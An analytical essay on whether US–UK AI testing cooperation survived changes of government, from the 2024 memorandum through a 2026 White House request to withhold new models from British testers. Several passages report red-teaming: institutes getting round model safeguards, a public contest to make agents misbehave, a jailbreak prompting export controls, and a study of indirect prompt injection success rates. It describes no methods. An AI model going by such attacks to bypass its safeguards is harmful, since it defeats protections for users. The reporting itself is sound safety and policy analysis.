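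The other half of the theory may still apply, because leaders also leave office for unrelated reasons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered his son money and trade, although Jordan's policies had barely changed. A new prime minister or president could give AI cooperation a similar fresh start if the earlier quarrel had been with their predecessor personally.

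Someone other than the leader may often be responsible for a breakdown in cooperation. McGillivray and Smith assumed that one leader makes all the decisions, and they left it to later research whether the responsible party might be a cabinet, a political party or a whole bureaucracy. In AI testing, it could also be a company. If an office in the White House or a developer's lawyers caused the breakdown, a new British prime minister would not necessarily fix it.

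### The case for informality

Governments have good reasons to choose non-binding agreements. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argued that informal agreements are useful precisely because their status is unclear. Governments can reach them quickly and quietly, avoid a fight over ratification, and change them later without starting again. He did not consider such agreements trivial, and pointed out that one had settled the Cuban missile crisis.

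American practice has moved a long way from treaties toward less formal agreements. Nyarko counted only 19 treaties that the Senate approved during Barack Obama's presidency. Bradley and colleagues described treaties as dying slowly for decades, first as executive agreements replaced them and now as non-binding documents overshadow both. Many of the most important American agreements of recent years have been wholly or largely non-binding. The AI memorandum's form is therefore quite normal and does not show that the two governments thought AI testing unimportant.

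Speed is a strong reason for the institutes to use agreements rather than treaties. A treaty negotiated in 2023 would have been written for that year's models and might still have been waiting for a Senate vote when Trump returned to office.

The main objection is that whatever makes an informal promise easy to give also makes it easy to abandon. Lipson accepted this, noting that a treaty stakes a country's reputation on keeping its word, while an informal promise is less visible and more open to interpretation. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements*, a presentation for the Council of Europe, lists the advantages of a binding text for negotiators, including that a partner damages its reputation if it breaks its word and that domestic courts can sometimes help. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because breaking a promise that outsiders haven't read does little harm to a government's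 reputation.

Britain also has to decide how much to invest in the partnership. Rice University's *New Rice book* quotes Ashley Leeds as saying that other countries will cooperate only if they believe the relationship will survive the next election. If the UK institute doubted this, it would be sensible to keep a full set of its own tests rather than rely on American ones. That would protect it from a sudden break, but the partnership would then save less, and there would be less reason to continue it.

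### Officials who know each other

Direct ties between officials below the level of ministers are a second source of durability. In 1974 the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described "transgovernmental relations", direct dealings between parts of different governments that presidents and cabinets do not closely control. Officials who do the same job in two countries often have more in common with each other than with the rest of their own governments, and they may even work together to persuade their own ministers. The international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter extended the idea in her 2004 book *A New World Order*, arguing that networks of regulators, judges and legislators already do much of the work of governing across borders. Banking supervisors, for example, have met in the Basel Committee since the 1970s. The committee has no treaty and no power to compel anyone,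 but it has outlasted many governments in all its member countries.

Officials can also slow a leader's change in foreign policy. As president of the Philippines, Rodrigo Duterte announced that he would move away from the United States and towards China. Mattes attributes his lack of follow-through partly to how ingrained the American alliance was in the bureaucracy.

However, such a network is least reliable when its subject becomes important, because under Keohane and Nye's definition officials have this freedom only while their leaders are not paying attention. Leaders could leave banking supervision to specialists for decades because it was dull. Frontier AI draws more political interest, and when a White House office takes an interest in who sees a new model, a friendly relationship between two testers will do little to protect their cooperation. Critics of Slaughter also object that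 voters cannot easily hold such networks to account, which gives a new minister a respectable reason to break one up. Ingrained habits also take time to form. The Philippine officials had decades of alliance behind them, whereas the two AI institutes had existed for barely fourteen months when Trump took office in January 2025.

### Is it like GCHQ and the NSA?

Press reports of the April 2024 memorandum described the partnership as modelled on the one between GCHQ and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts and decodes foreign communications. The comparison is flattering, since that partnership grew out of wartime codebreaking and has lasted through every change of president and prime minister since 1946.

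The signals intelligence partnership between the United States and Britain was founded on the UKUSA agreement of March 1946, which two intelligence boards signed without asking Congress or Parliament. The two governments kept it secret and did not publish the text until 2010. Either side can end the agreement at any time by giving notice, but while it is in force it requires them to exchange everything they produce from foreign communications, unless one side asks for an exception and the other agrees.

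| | GCHQ and the NSA | The UK and US AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Two intelligence boards signed it; either side can leave on notice | Two ministers signed it; the exit terms are not public |
| Secrecy | The text stayed secret for 64 years | The partnership is public, the full text apparently is not |
| Rule on sharing | Everything, unless both agree to an exception | Whatever national laws and company contracts allow |
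| Staff | Long-standing postings inside each other's agencies | An intention to exchange staff |
| What Britain gives | Listening sites around the world and skilled codebreakers | Skilled testers and private tests |
| What America gives | Money, satellites and computing on a much larger scale | Influence over the companies that build most leading models |
| Who owns the material | The agencies | The developers |

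Cooperation between the AI institutes resembles that between GCHQ and the NSA in being informal and uneven, with Britain offering skill and America offering scale. There are few other similarities. GCHQ and the NSA can promise each other the intelligence they collect because they own it, whereas the AI institutes mostly test models that belong to others and cannot promise to share them. The intelligence agencies have also built things together that would be expensive to separate, such as the large American listening station at Menwith Hill in Yorkshire. The US AI institute could stop working with its British counterpart without closing any facilities.

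Secrecy has probably helped intelligence-sharing agreements last, because a new president could not have campaigned against an agreement that the public had never heard of. The AI partnership began with a press release and had "safety" in its name, so any incoming government could see whose project it was.

Even the intelligence partnership has been interrupted. Historians of GCHQ describe how the United States briefly cut the flow of intelligence to Britain in the summer of 1973, when Henry Kissinger was angry with Edward Heath's government over its approach to Europe. No election or change of leader had caused the cut. The usual explanation for its brevity is that the two countries' intelligence systems were too entangled to separate for long. American displeasure could also interrupt cooperation between the AI institutes, which lack the entanglement that would make a break painful for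 the United States.

### What the AI cases should look like if this research is right

Some of the events that could test these ideas have already happened, and they could still prove any of the ideas wrong.

1. Changes of government will leave the text in place. Democracies rarely break commitments formally when the leader's supporters change. A notice of termination in a new leader's first year would count against this, as would a replacement text that dropped the institutes. If joint tests and model access also carried on undisturbed, the research would have been too gloomy about the lower-profile work.

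2. Serious interruptions will follow changes in what the cooperation is worth, such as a much more dangerous model or a trade dispute, and will not cluster around elections. If most of them came within a few months of a new president or prime minister, changes of government would be a bigger threat than the alliance studies suggest.

3. Where the cause is a quarrel with a particular leader, cooperation will recover soon after that leader goes. A recovery while both leaders are still in office would point to some other cause, and so would a break that continued under a successor.

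4. Contacts between officials will survive political change for as long as senior politicians ignore them, and will give way once the White House or Downing Street takes a close interest. Testing that went on for months against a clear instruction from the top would refute this. So would a collapse that began when one director resigned, with no political pressure at all, because it would mean there had never been much of a network beyond that person.

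## Did US–UK testing survive the change from Biden to Trump?

The testing survived, although the two institutes did less of it visibly together. Between April 2024 and spring 2026, the governing party changed in the UK and then in the US. The UK change altered almost nothing that outsiders can see. After the US change, both institutes got new names and the American one got new tasks, but American developers kept giving both institutes unreleased models.

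### From Sunak to Starmer

Labour won the British general election of 4 July 2024, and Peter Kyle replaced Michelle Donelan as technology secretary. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, which could have made the institute's voluntary work with developers more like regulation. No law requiring developers to hand over models followed, and the institute kept its name and stayed in the same department. The UK government left its summary of the 2024 memorandum online, under a banner marking it as a Sunak government publication.

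The UK institute's access to models grew after the UK election. In June, Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, reported that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were thought to have given it models. By December it had also tested an OpenAI model before release. The election probably had little to do with this, but a new government hostile to the institute could have hindered it. Starmer's arrival was still an easy test of whether cooperation survives a change of government, because Labour did not object to what the Conservatives had set up.

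### Two joint tests at the end of the Biden administration

The institutes published results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, about a month before Trump's inauguration. In both exercises, each institute ran its own tests before the model's release and compared the model with the same few older ones.

The Sonnet scores below are from NIST, and the o1 scores are from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The best comparison model's score is in brackets.

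| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: "apprentice" level cyber challenges | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the most that humans achieved | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

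On cyber tasks, o1 looked like a clear advance over older models in the US institute's tests but a step back in the UK institute's. In the US tests, it solved 18 of the 40 public challenges, four more than the best older model, including three cryptography problems that none of the older models had solved. On the UK institute's apprentice-level challenges, it did worse than an older model. The version the institutes tested had trouble using software tools, so they adapted their agent software to help it recover from errors. NIST noted that a better-tuned version might have scored higher.

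Only the US institute published its biology findings. Both models scored about as well as the older models on multiple-choice research questions. Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of these questions, though it sometimes beat the experts when the testers gave it bioinformatics software. The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet, and both found they could get round the version of the safeguards they were given.

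American testing was already partly a national security matter under Biden. The National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped the US institute test o1, and health and homeland security officials helped with the biological testing.

The tests of Sonnet and o1 involved enough shared planning to be called joint, since the two institutes chose the same comparison models and published one set of findings together. There is no sign, however, that staff from both institutes ran any of the tests as one team. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and described the work on Sonnet as parallel testing. The technical report on o1 (NIST, 2024) has separate sections for the American and British methods.

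The institutes also seem to have kept the memorandum's promise of a joint test on a public model. According to NIST, they and Singapore's institute tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. On a set of school-level maths problems, Singapore first scored 89.9, but debugging raised its score to 96.2, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8. Most of the original gap came from the testing setup, so institutes have good reason to compare methods before results.

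### Which changes in 2025 were only changes of wording?

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Biden administration had set up the US institute after that order, and NIST had described the institute's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as building on the order. But the institute was part of NIST, and revoking the order did not close it or cancel the agreements.

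Three weeks later, at an international AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's closing declaration. On 14 February the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. Many people took this as a gesture to Washington, and the timing makes that plausible.

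The British institute's work changed modestly when it was renamed. The government announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and added a team on criminal misuse, such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute kept its work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons.

The American changes of June 2025 went further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "Safety" from the US institute's name and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He still assigned the institute to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but he added two new tasks, assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The second new task is awkward for the partnership because the UK institute is part of a government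 that regulates American technology companies.

The institutes were renamed, but their testing changed little. When they tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in spring 2025, they looked at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber skills and the model's ability to act on its own, which is close to what they had covered in late 2024. OpenAI has since described the US institute as created under Biden and strengthened under Trump. That description is fair as far as testing goes, though OpenAI had an interest in presenting the institute as bipartisan because it was arguing at the time for federal testing to take the lead over state laws.

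### The work that continued in 2025

The earliest evidence of cooperation under Trump dates from about ten weeks after his inauguration. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the UK institute and several developers sponsored a public contest in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper on the contest, lists 22 models, several of them unreleased. Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran the contest, announced on 2 April that the US institute had joined as a judge. Joining with four days left was a small commitment, but it showed that the US institute was willing to appear publicly alongside its British partner even though it had lost its director and its own future was unsettled.

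The test of Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* from May 2025 describes "joint pre-deployment testing" by the two institutes, and Anthropic promised each of them a minimally redacted copy of its report on the model's capabilities. Four months into the new administration, this was the same kind of exercise as in 2024. However, Anthropic may have used the word "joint" partly out of habit, as it had used almost the same sentence about the October 2024 test. The institutes published no report of their own this time, and Anthropic described their assessments as independent.

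In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI also named both institutes among the outsiders it had worked with to check for serious risks.

The fullest accounts came on 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published one. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), whose title uses the institutes' usual abbreviations, describes two separate projects:

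- The US institute tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. It had early access and later attacked the released version. In July it found two new security flaws, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.
- The UK institute began testing safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It met OpenAI's staff roughly once a week and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. By the end, it judged the safeguards substantially stronger.

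OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased prototypes of safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. The work ran continuously for several months, and the access was considerably deeper than in 2024, when the institutes tested models during a short window before launch.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes tested the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. The institutes found several kinds of weakness, and one finding led the company to redesign part of its system. At the busiest times, Anthropic was in daily contact with its government partners. It credits most of the findings to "government red-teamers" without distinguishing the two institutes, so outsiders can't tell whether the institutes attacked the filters together or separately.

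Two Anthropic documents from that summer appear inconsistent about Claude Opus 4.1. In August, Anthropic reported that governments had done no new pre-release evaluations of the model because it was only a small improvement. In September, it included Opus 4.1 among the models whose filters the institutes had tested before release. The most likely explanation is that the institutes tested the filters but did not repeat their tests of the model's capabilities.

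The companies and both governments all had reasons to praise the partnership that month, because Trump and Starmer were about to sign the Technology Prosperity Deal. The praise therefore deserves little weight, but the dates, the kinds of access and the number of reports are stronger evidence. The US government also confirmed the work in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which describes the US institute's research and evaluations as completed "in partnership with" the UK institute. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the collaboration successful.

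"In partnership" probably means that the institutes exchanged information. The OpenAI projects were parallel, since each institute tested something different. The work with Anthropic was at least parallel and may have been joint. Anthropic wrote that each institute worked under its "respective" agreement with the company, so even if the work was joint, each institute got Anthropic's models separately. This differs a little from the UK institute's original plan. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* listed sharing model access among the things the 2024 agreement would bring.

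### The Technology Prosperity Deal stalls

Trump himself signed the deal of 18 September 2025, which included the partnership. A week later, NIST described the institutes' continuing work using the deal's phrases about measurement, standards and understanding advanced models, but did not repeat the one about exchanging staff.

The United States suspended the deal within three months. British officials confirmed this on 16 December, according to Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). American officials were unhappy with Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and restrictions on food imports. British ministers insisted they would not negotiate away the tax or the digital rules.

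The dispute over the tax began before the technology deal. Britain takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users, as Kirkwood (2026) explains in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. Trump's first administration threatened tariffs over the tax in 2020. In May 2025, the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet* summarizing the new trade arrangement with Britain called the tax discriminatory and demanded its prompt removal. Four months later the two governments signed the technology deal anyway, but made its effect depend on progress on trade.

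Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, used that link to justify the suspension. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*, he cited the relevant section of the deal and said he hoped to resume work once Britain had made "substantial progress" on its trade commitments. He also said he looked forward to continuing collaboration on AI. TRT World reported that the British government replied that it wanted to resume "as quickly as possible".

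No change of leader caused this, because the president and prime minister who had signed the deal were both still in office. That fits the research on alliances quite well. Nobody had complained about the testing, but the same document also covered subjects that trade negotiators cared about.

The British government told Parliament very little about what had stopped. A member of the Lords asked what the reported suspension meant for collaboration on AI. Baroness Lloyd's reply of 2 January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), mentioned recent progress on quantum research and fusion but not the two institutes. On 27 January another minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked simply whether the deal was suspended. Parallel Parliament records that he, like Lloyd, looked forward to resuming work, and in almost the same words.

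The deal partly revived in February. Angela Christy of Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported on 25 February that officials had begun talks on civil nuclear technology and a joint fusion summit. According to the Greek site Liberal.gr, which drew on the same story, Starmer's trade envoy and the US Trade Representative had agreed at Davos in January to restart the nuclear part, and British officials had held constructive talks with Kratsios about technology in general. Neither account lists AI among the parts that had restarted. In October 2026 Kirkwood described the revival as partial and the disputes over the tax and online safety as unresolved.

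### Did the institutes stop working together?

The suspension probably did not stop US–UK testing, although the evidence for the winter of 2025–26 is thin. It cost the institutes no money, and neither government announced an end to their older memorandum. Kratsios's statement could be read as covering everything the deal mentions, including the institutes, but no official is on record as telling them to stop.

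The best evidence that the US and UK institutes kept in touch is a March 2026 paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Three of its authors worked at the US institute and two at the UK institute. The paper covers attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It draws on another public contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model proved vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

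The UK institute sponsored the contest and helped design its scenarios. The US institute, CAISI, contributed to the methods of analysis, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which names the UK institute as a partner. Both institutes received the full data.

The paper is inconclusive evidence that US–UK testing survived, because the contest, and perhaps most of the analysis, could have taken place before December. A public contest run by a company is also politically easier than a secret test of a new model. But if the US government had wanted to freeze the institutes' cooperation, it could easily have kept its staff's names off the paper. Instead, the US institute promoted the paper.

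No joint test of an unreleased model between December 2025 and spring 2026 is publicly known. This is not strong evidence that none took place, because the test of Claude Opus 4 is known only from a paragraph near the end of a long Anthropic document. The UK institute's own testing clearly continued. According to Westminster Brief, a minister answering an MP's question in May 2026 about the government's contact with developers praised the institute as one of the few labs in the world working with all the frontier companies.

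On the five levels, the period from Trump's inauguration to spring 2026 looks like this:

| Level | Did it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The text stands | Yes | Neither government announced an end to the 2024 memorandum; the 2025 deal was suspended but not cancelled |
| Both institutes exist and are funded | Yes | Both kept testing under new names |
| They exchange information and staff | Information, yes; staff, unknown | NIST confirmed work "in partnership" in 2025, and staff of both wrote a paper together in 2026 |
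| They run joint tests | Only partly | Anthropic reported one in May 2025; later work was mostly parallel or on public contests |
| They have access to unreleased models | Yes, and it deepened | Developers gave them longer access and versions with fewer safeguards |

The fourth level is the hardest to score. In late 2024 the institutes published two joint evaluations of new models within a month, then none in the next sixteen months. They may have continued in private, or decided that working separately on different problems was a better use of scarce staff. OpenAI argued that ongoing work can be more valuable than one-off tests before a launch, and its own example supports this. If so, part of the apparent decline was an improvement in the testing.

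### Why it lasted

The 2024 memorandum may have protected the testing work. In spring 2025 it was the only document between the two governments that dealt with testing, and it gave officials at the US institute some justification for continuing while the new administration was still deciding what the institute was for. When the administration later wrote its own document with Britain, it could include a partnership that was already working.

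The alternative explanation is that the work lasted because it was cheap, technical and useful to the new government. The US institute had little money, and British testers cost it nothing. Trump's AI Action Plan gave the institute the job of helping to protect American companies from security risks, and finding flaws in ChatGPT Agent was part of that job. The developers also got skilled testing for free. Few voters had heard of the testing, so Trump would have gained no credit by ending it.

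Some parts of the 2024 memorandum were of little use to the new administration, and these did not last. The 2025 deal dropped the aim of keeping the two countries' AI safety policies aligned, and joint public reports on new models stopped. Security testing, which the administration wanted, continued and in some ways deepened. If the signed text had protected the cooperation, the parts the administration had little use for should have lasted about as well as the rest. The institutes were still publishing together three months after the 2025 deal was suspended, which also suggests that their cooperation did not depend on the signed text.

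Usefulness therefore seems the better explanation, though an incomplete one. The older memorandum was in place throughout, so we don't know how the institutes would have behaved without an agreement. The memorandum probably helped most in 2024, when both governments were keen and the institutes used it to learn each other's methods. After that, continuing was easier than stopping, though that would hold only while Washington still thought British testing was worth having.

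## Why did Washington halt British access to new models in September 2026, and why did it relent?

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until American officials had reviewed them. It dropped the request within weeks. An American official said the aim was to secure American systems first, which is probably part of the reason. But the White House had also spent the summer taking over many decisions about who could use the strongest American models, at home and abroad.

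### What changed in June

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and limited it to a small group of users because of its hacking skills. The UK institute was the only non-American government body to receive it for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. In Washington, the model made AI testing a matter of cyber defence. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates that defence from the White House, held two meetings on the subject with companies and trade groups around the end of April, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). It also briefed developers on a planned order that would let intelligence agencies review new models, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan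 to Review Models Before Release*.

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber skill to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

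The 30 days end when a model is released to partners, not to the public. The order does not mention foreign governments, but if the UK institute counts as a trusted partner, it gets access later than the US government by design. British testers need several weeks to run a full set of tests, so a 30-day American head start could easily use up the time they have before a launch.

The order does not name the US institute either. Its parent body, NIST, is on the list of agencies to consult about the voluntary framework, but not on the list for deciding which models the framework covers.

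Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power when it sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable, a limited version of Mythos, had gone on general release only that week, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

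The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way to bypass the models' safeguards, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a later Financial Times story. The European Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026).

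In the same month, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. A source told Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, that both the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. The limit excluded most Americans as well as foreigners.

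Meanwhile, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the US institute to stop publishing model assessments while the administration put the June order into effect, according to unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. The sources also said that some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving the institute's power, while White House advisers, including David Sacks, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the release of new models. The only official the story cites by name, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston, said that the whole administration was working closely together.

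The US institute continued to test models in private, but the British now had to deal with a US security office that was gaining control over access and had no known agreement with them. Their partner under the 2024 memorandum was a civilian testing body used to sharing results.

The two institutes still worked together that summer. The AI Security Institute lists a joint evaluation with its American counterpart of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models. So the halt on American publications did not stop a joint report from appearing in Britain. This was an easy case, though, since the institutes needed nothing from an American developer and the result was favourable to American companies.

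### From Mythos 5.1 to the reversal

On 4 August the administration met technology companies to finalise the review process, which would apply only to closed models, meaning those whose developers keep tight control of them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* later reported, based on two unnamed sources cited by CNBC, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of organisations in their early-access programmes for their strongest models. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

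British officials saw that they might lose access to the newest models. In August, weeks before they did, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the release of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations only | 0 |
| 9 September | The press reports that the UK institute did not receive it | 8 |
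| 22 September | Trump meets Burnham in New York; Anthropic and OpenAI release three other models | 21 |
| 24 September | The press reports the White House's request to both companies | 23 |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the request | 24 |
| 11 October | The press reports that Washington has reversed it | 40 |
| 12 October | Britain's AI minister announces that tests of the latest models are under way | 41 |

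Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic presented it as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity. It was also the first model for which Anthropic left the UK institute out of pre-release evaluations, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared the start of a trend in which the institute would no longer see the most advanced models. Some in Whitehall already suspected, without confirmation, that the White House had asked Anthropic to exclude the institute.

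Henry de Zoete, by then the UK institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that month. According to the extract in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said that his institute was talking to Anthropic daily and that the company had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

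Parliament was having some trouble reaching the institute. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that a meeting requested in July had not been confirmed until that week. Byrne wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and his letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), does not mention Mythos.

Politico reported the White House's request on 24 September. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official, also unnamed in the version that Business Standard carried, confirmed the report to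 Bloomberg the next day. The British government's statement neither confirmed nor denied the report, and stressed that the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

The press reported the reversal 17 days after it reported the request and 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. Both figures only approximate the length of the interruption. The 17 days run between news reports, and the White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it. The 40 days assume that Anthropic held Mythos 5.1 back because of that request or an earlier one like it, but Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far. The longer figure is probably the better one for the British testers, who had been without a major model since 1 September, whatever the cause.

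The request may also have affected the 22 September models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover them, but neither company confirmed this.

### Was it the policy for "every new frontier model"?

The senior American official told Politico that the White House had made the request because the companies were American, and that this had been its policy with "every new frontier model".

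The official was wrong if the policy was to keep models from the British until their public release. On 16 June a British minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That case might not count, since the June order was only two weeks old and the companies had not yet agreed a review process. GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence, because the UK institute tested it before release around the beginning of September, a month after the August meeting and at about the time the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1.

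The official may instead have meant that the Americans review new models before partners get access. OpenAI could have given Astra to the US government in August, waited for the review to finish, and then given it to the British before the public launch. That would fit everything known about Astra, but nobody has published the dates that would confirm it.

A simple rule of "Americans first" does not easily explain the handling of Mythos 5.1. Approved American organisations had the model from 1 September, so American reviewers had presumably seen it by then. The British should have been next, but there was no sign by 24 September that they had received it. The official said the White House wanted time to secure American systems as well as to review the model, which could explain the delay. But systems are never completely secure, so waiting until they are could go on indefinitely.

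The relaxed safeguards of Mythos 5.1 might also explain the difference. It would be reasonable to guard such a model more closely than one meant for general release, although the UK institute often works with versions that have fewer safeguards.

Outsiders can't tell whether the policy was an established rule or the official's description of a few separate decisions, because the administration had kept the framework secret. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. The signatories included prominent groups from both left and right, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

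### What was Washington trying to achieve?

The official explanation, that Washington wanted to secure American systems first, comes from one unnamed person. The order Trump signed in June gives it some support, since the order's scheme puts the government ahead of other partners and links early access to the defence of critical infrastructure. The explanation also makes practical sense, because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software gives an advantage to whoever has it, and each extra holder adds to the risk of a leak. But the UK institute had already tested earlier Mythos models, and it reports the flaws it finds in models to their developers. Making it wait probably gained the United States little security and delayed some useful findings.

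**A general restriction of foreign access** is the best-documented explanation. Lutnick signed the June letter, and de Zoete stated under his own name that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Neither gave this as the reason for the September request, so the link is an inference, though a fairly safe one. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access to frontier AI as undergoing "securitisation", a security studies term for recasting an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and a narrower circle of decision-makers. The UK institute was inside the circle in April and outside it in September, with no reported change in its own conduct.

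These two explanations are compatible and together account for most of what happened. An administration that sees a model as something like a weapon will want to arm and protect itself with it before sharing it with allies.

**The dispute with Anthropic** is only a limited explanation for the halt. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" around March. But by early May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass that label, and in September OpenAI received the same request as Anthropic. The dispute may help to explain why Anthropic complied. The company had lost two models for most of June, and the Financial Times reported that it was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, at a valuation of close to $1 trillion. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic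 να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek version of Politico's story, describes a choice between withholding models from a well-resourced tester and displeasing the White House. Anthropic's position made that choice easy and the request nearly equivalent to an order.

**Disagreement over global AI rules** was in the news that same week. Burnham used his trip to the United Nations to call for a single set of global principles and to promote the UK institute's part in them, while Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Bloomberg's story covered this dispute alongside the halt in access, but quoted nobody saying that one had caused the other. The timing doesn't fit either, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 three weeks before the trip. Britain also didn't give up the idea to get its access back. The day before the reversal was confirmed, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access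 to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the AI minister was expected to repeat Burnham's ambitions in his speech, and described them as a possible source of further friction.

### The same president and a new prime minister

In September 2025, Trump signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which promised a closer partnership between the British and American AI institutes. A year later, with no American election in between, his White House asked developers to bypass the British institute. The press reported the reversal of that request before the midterm elections.

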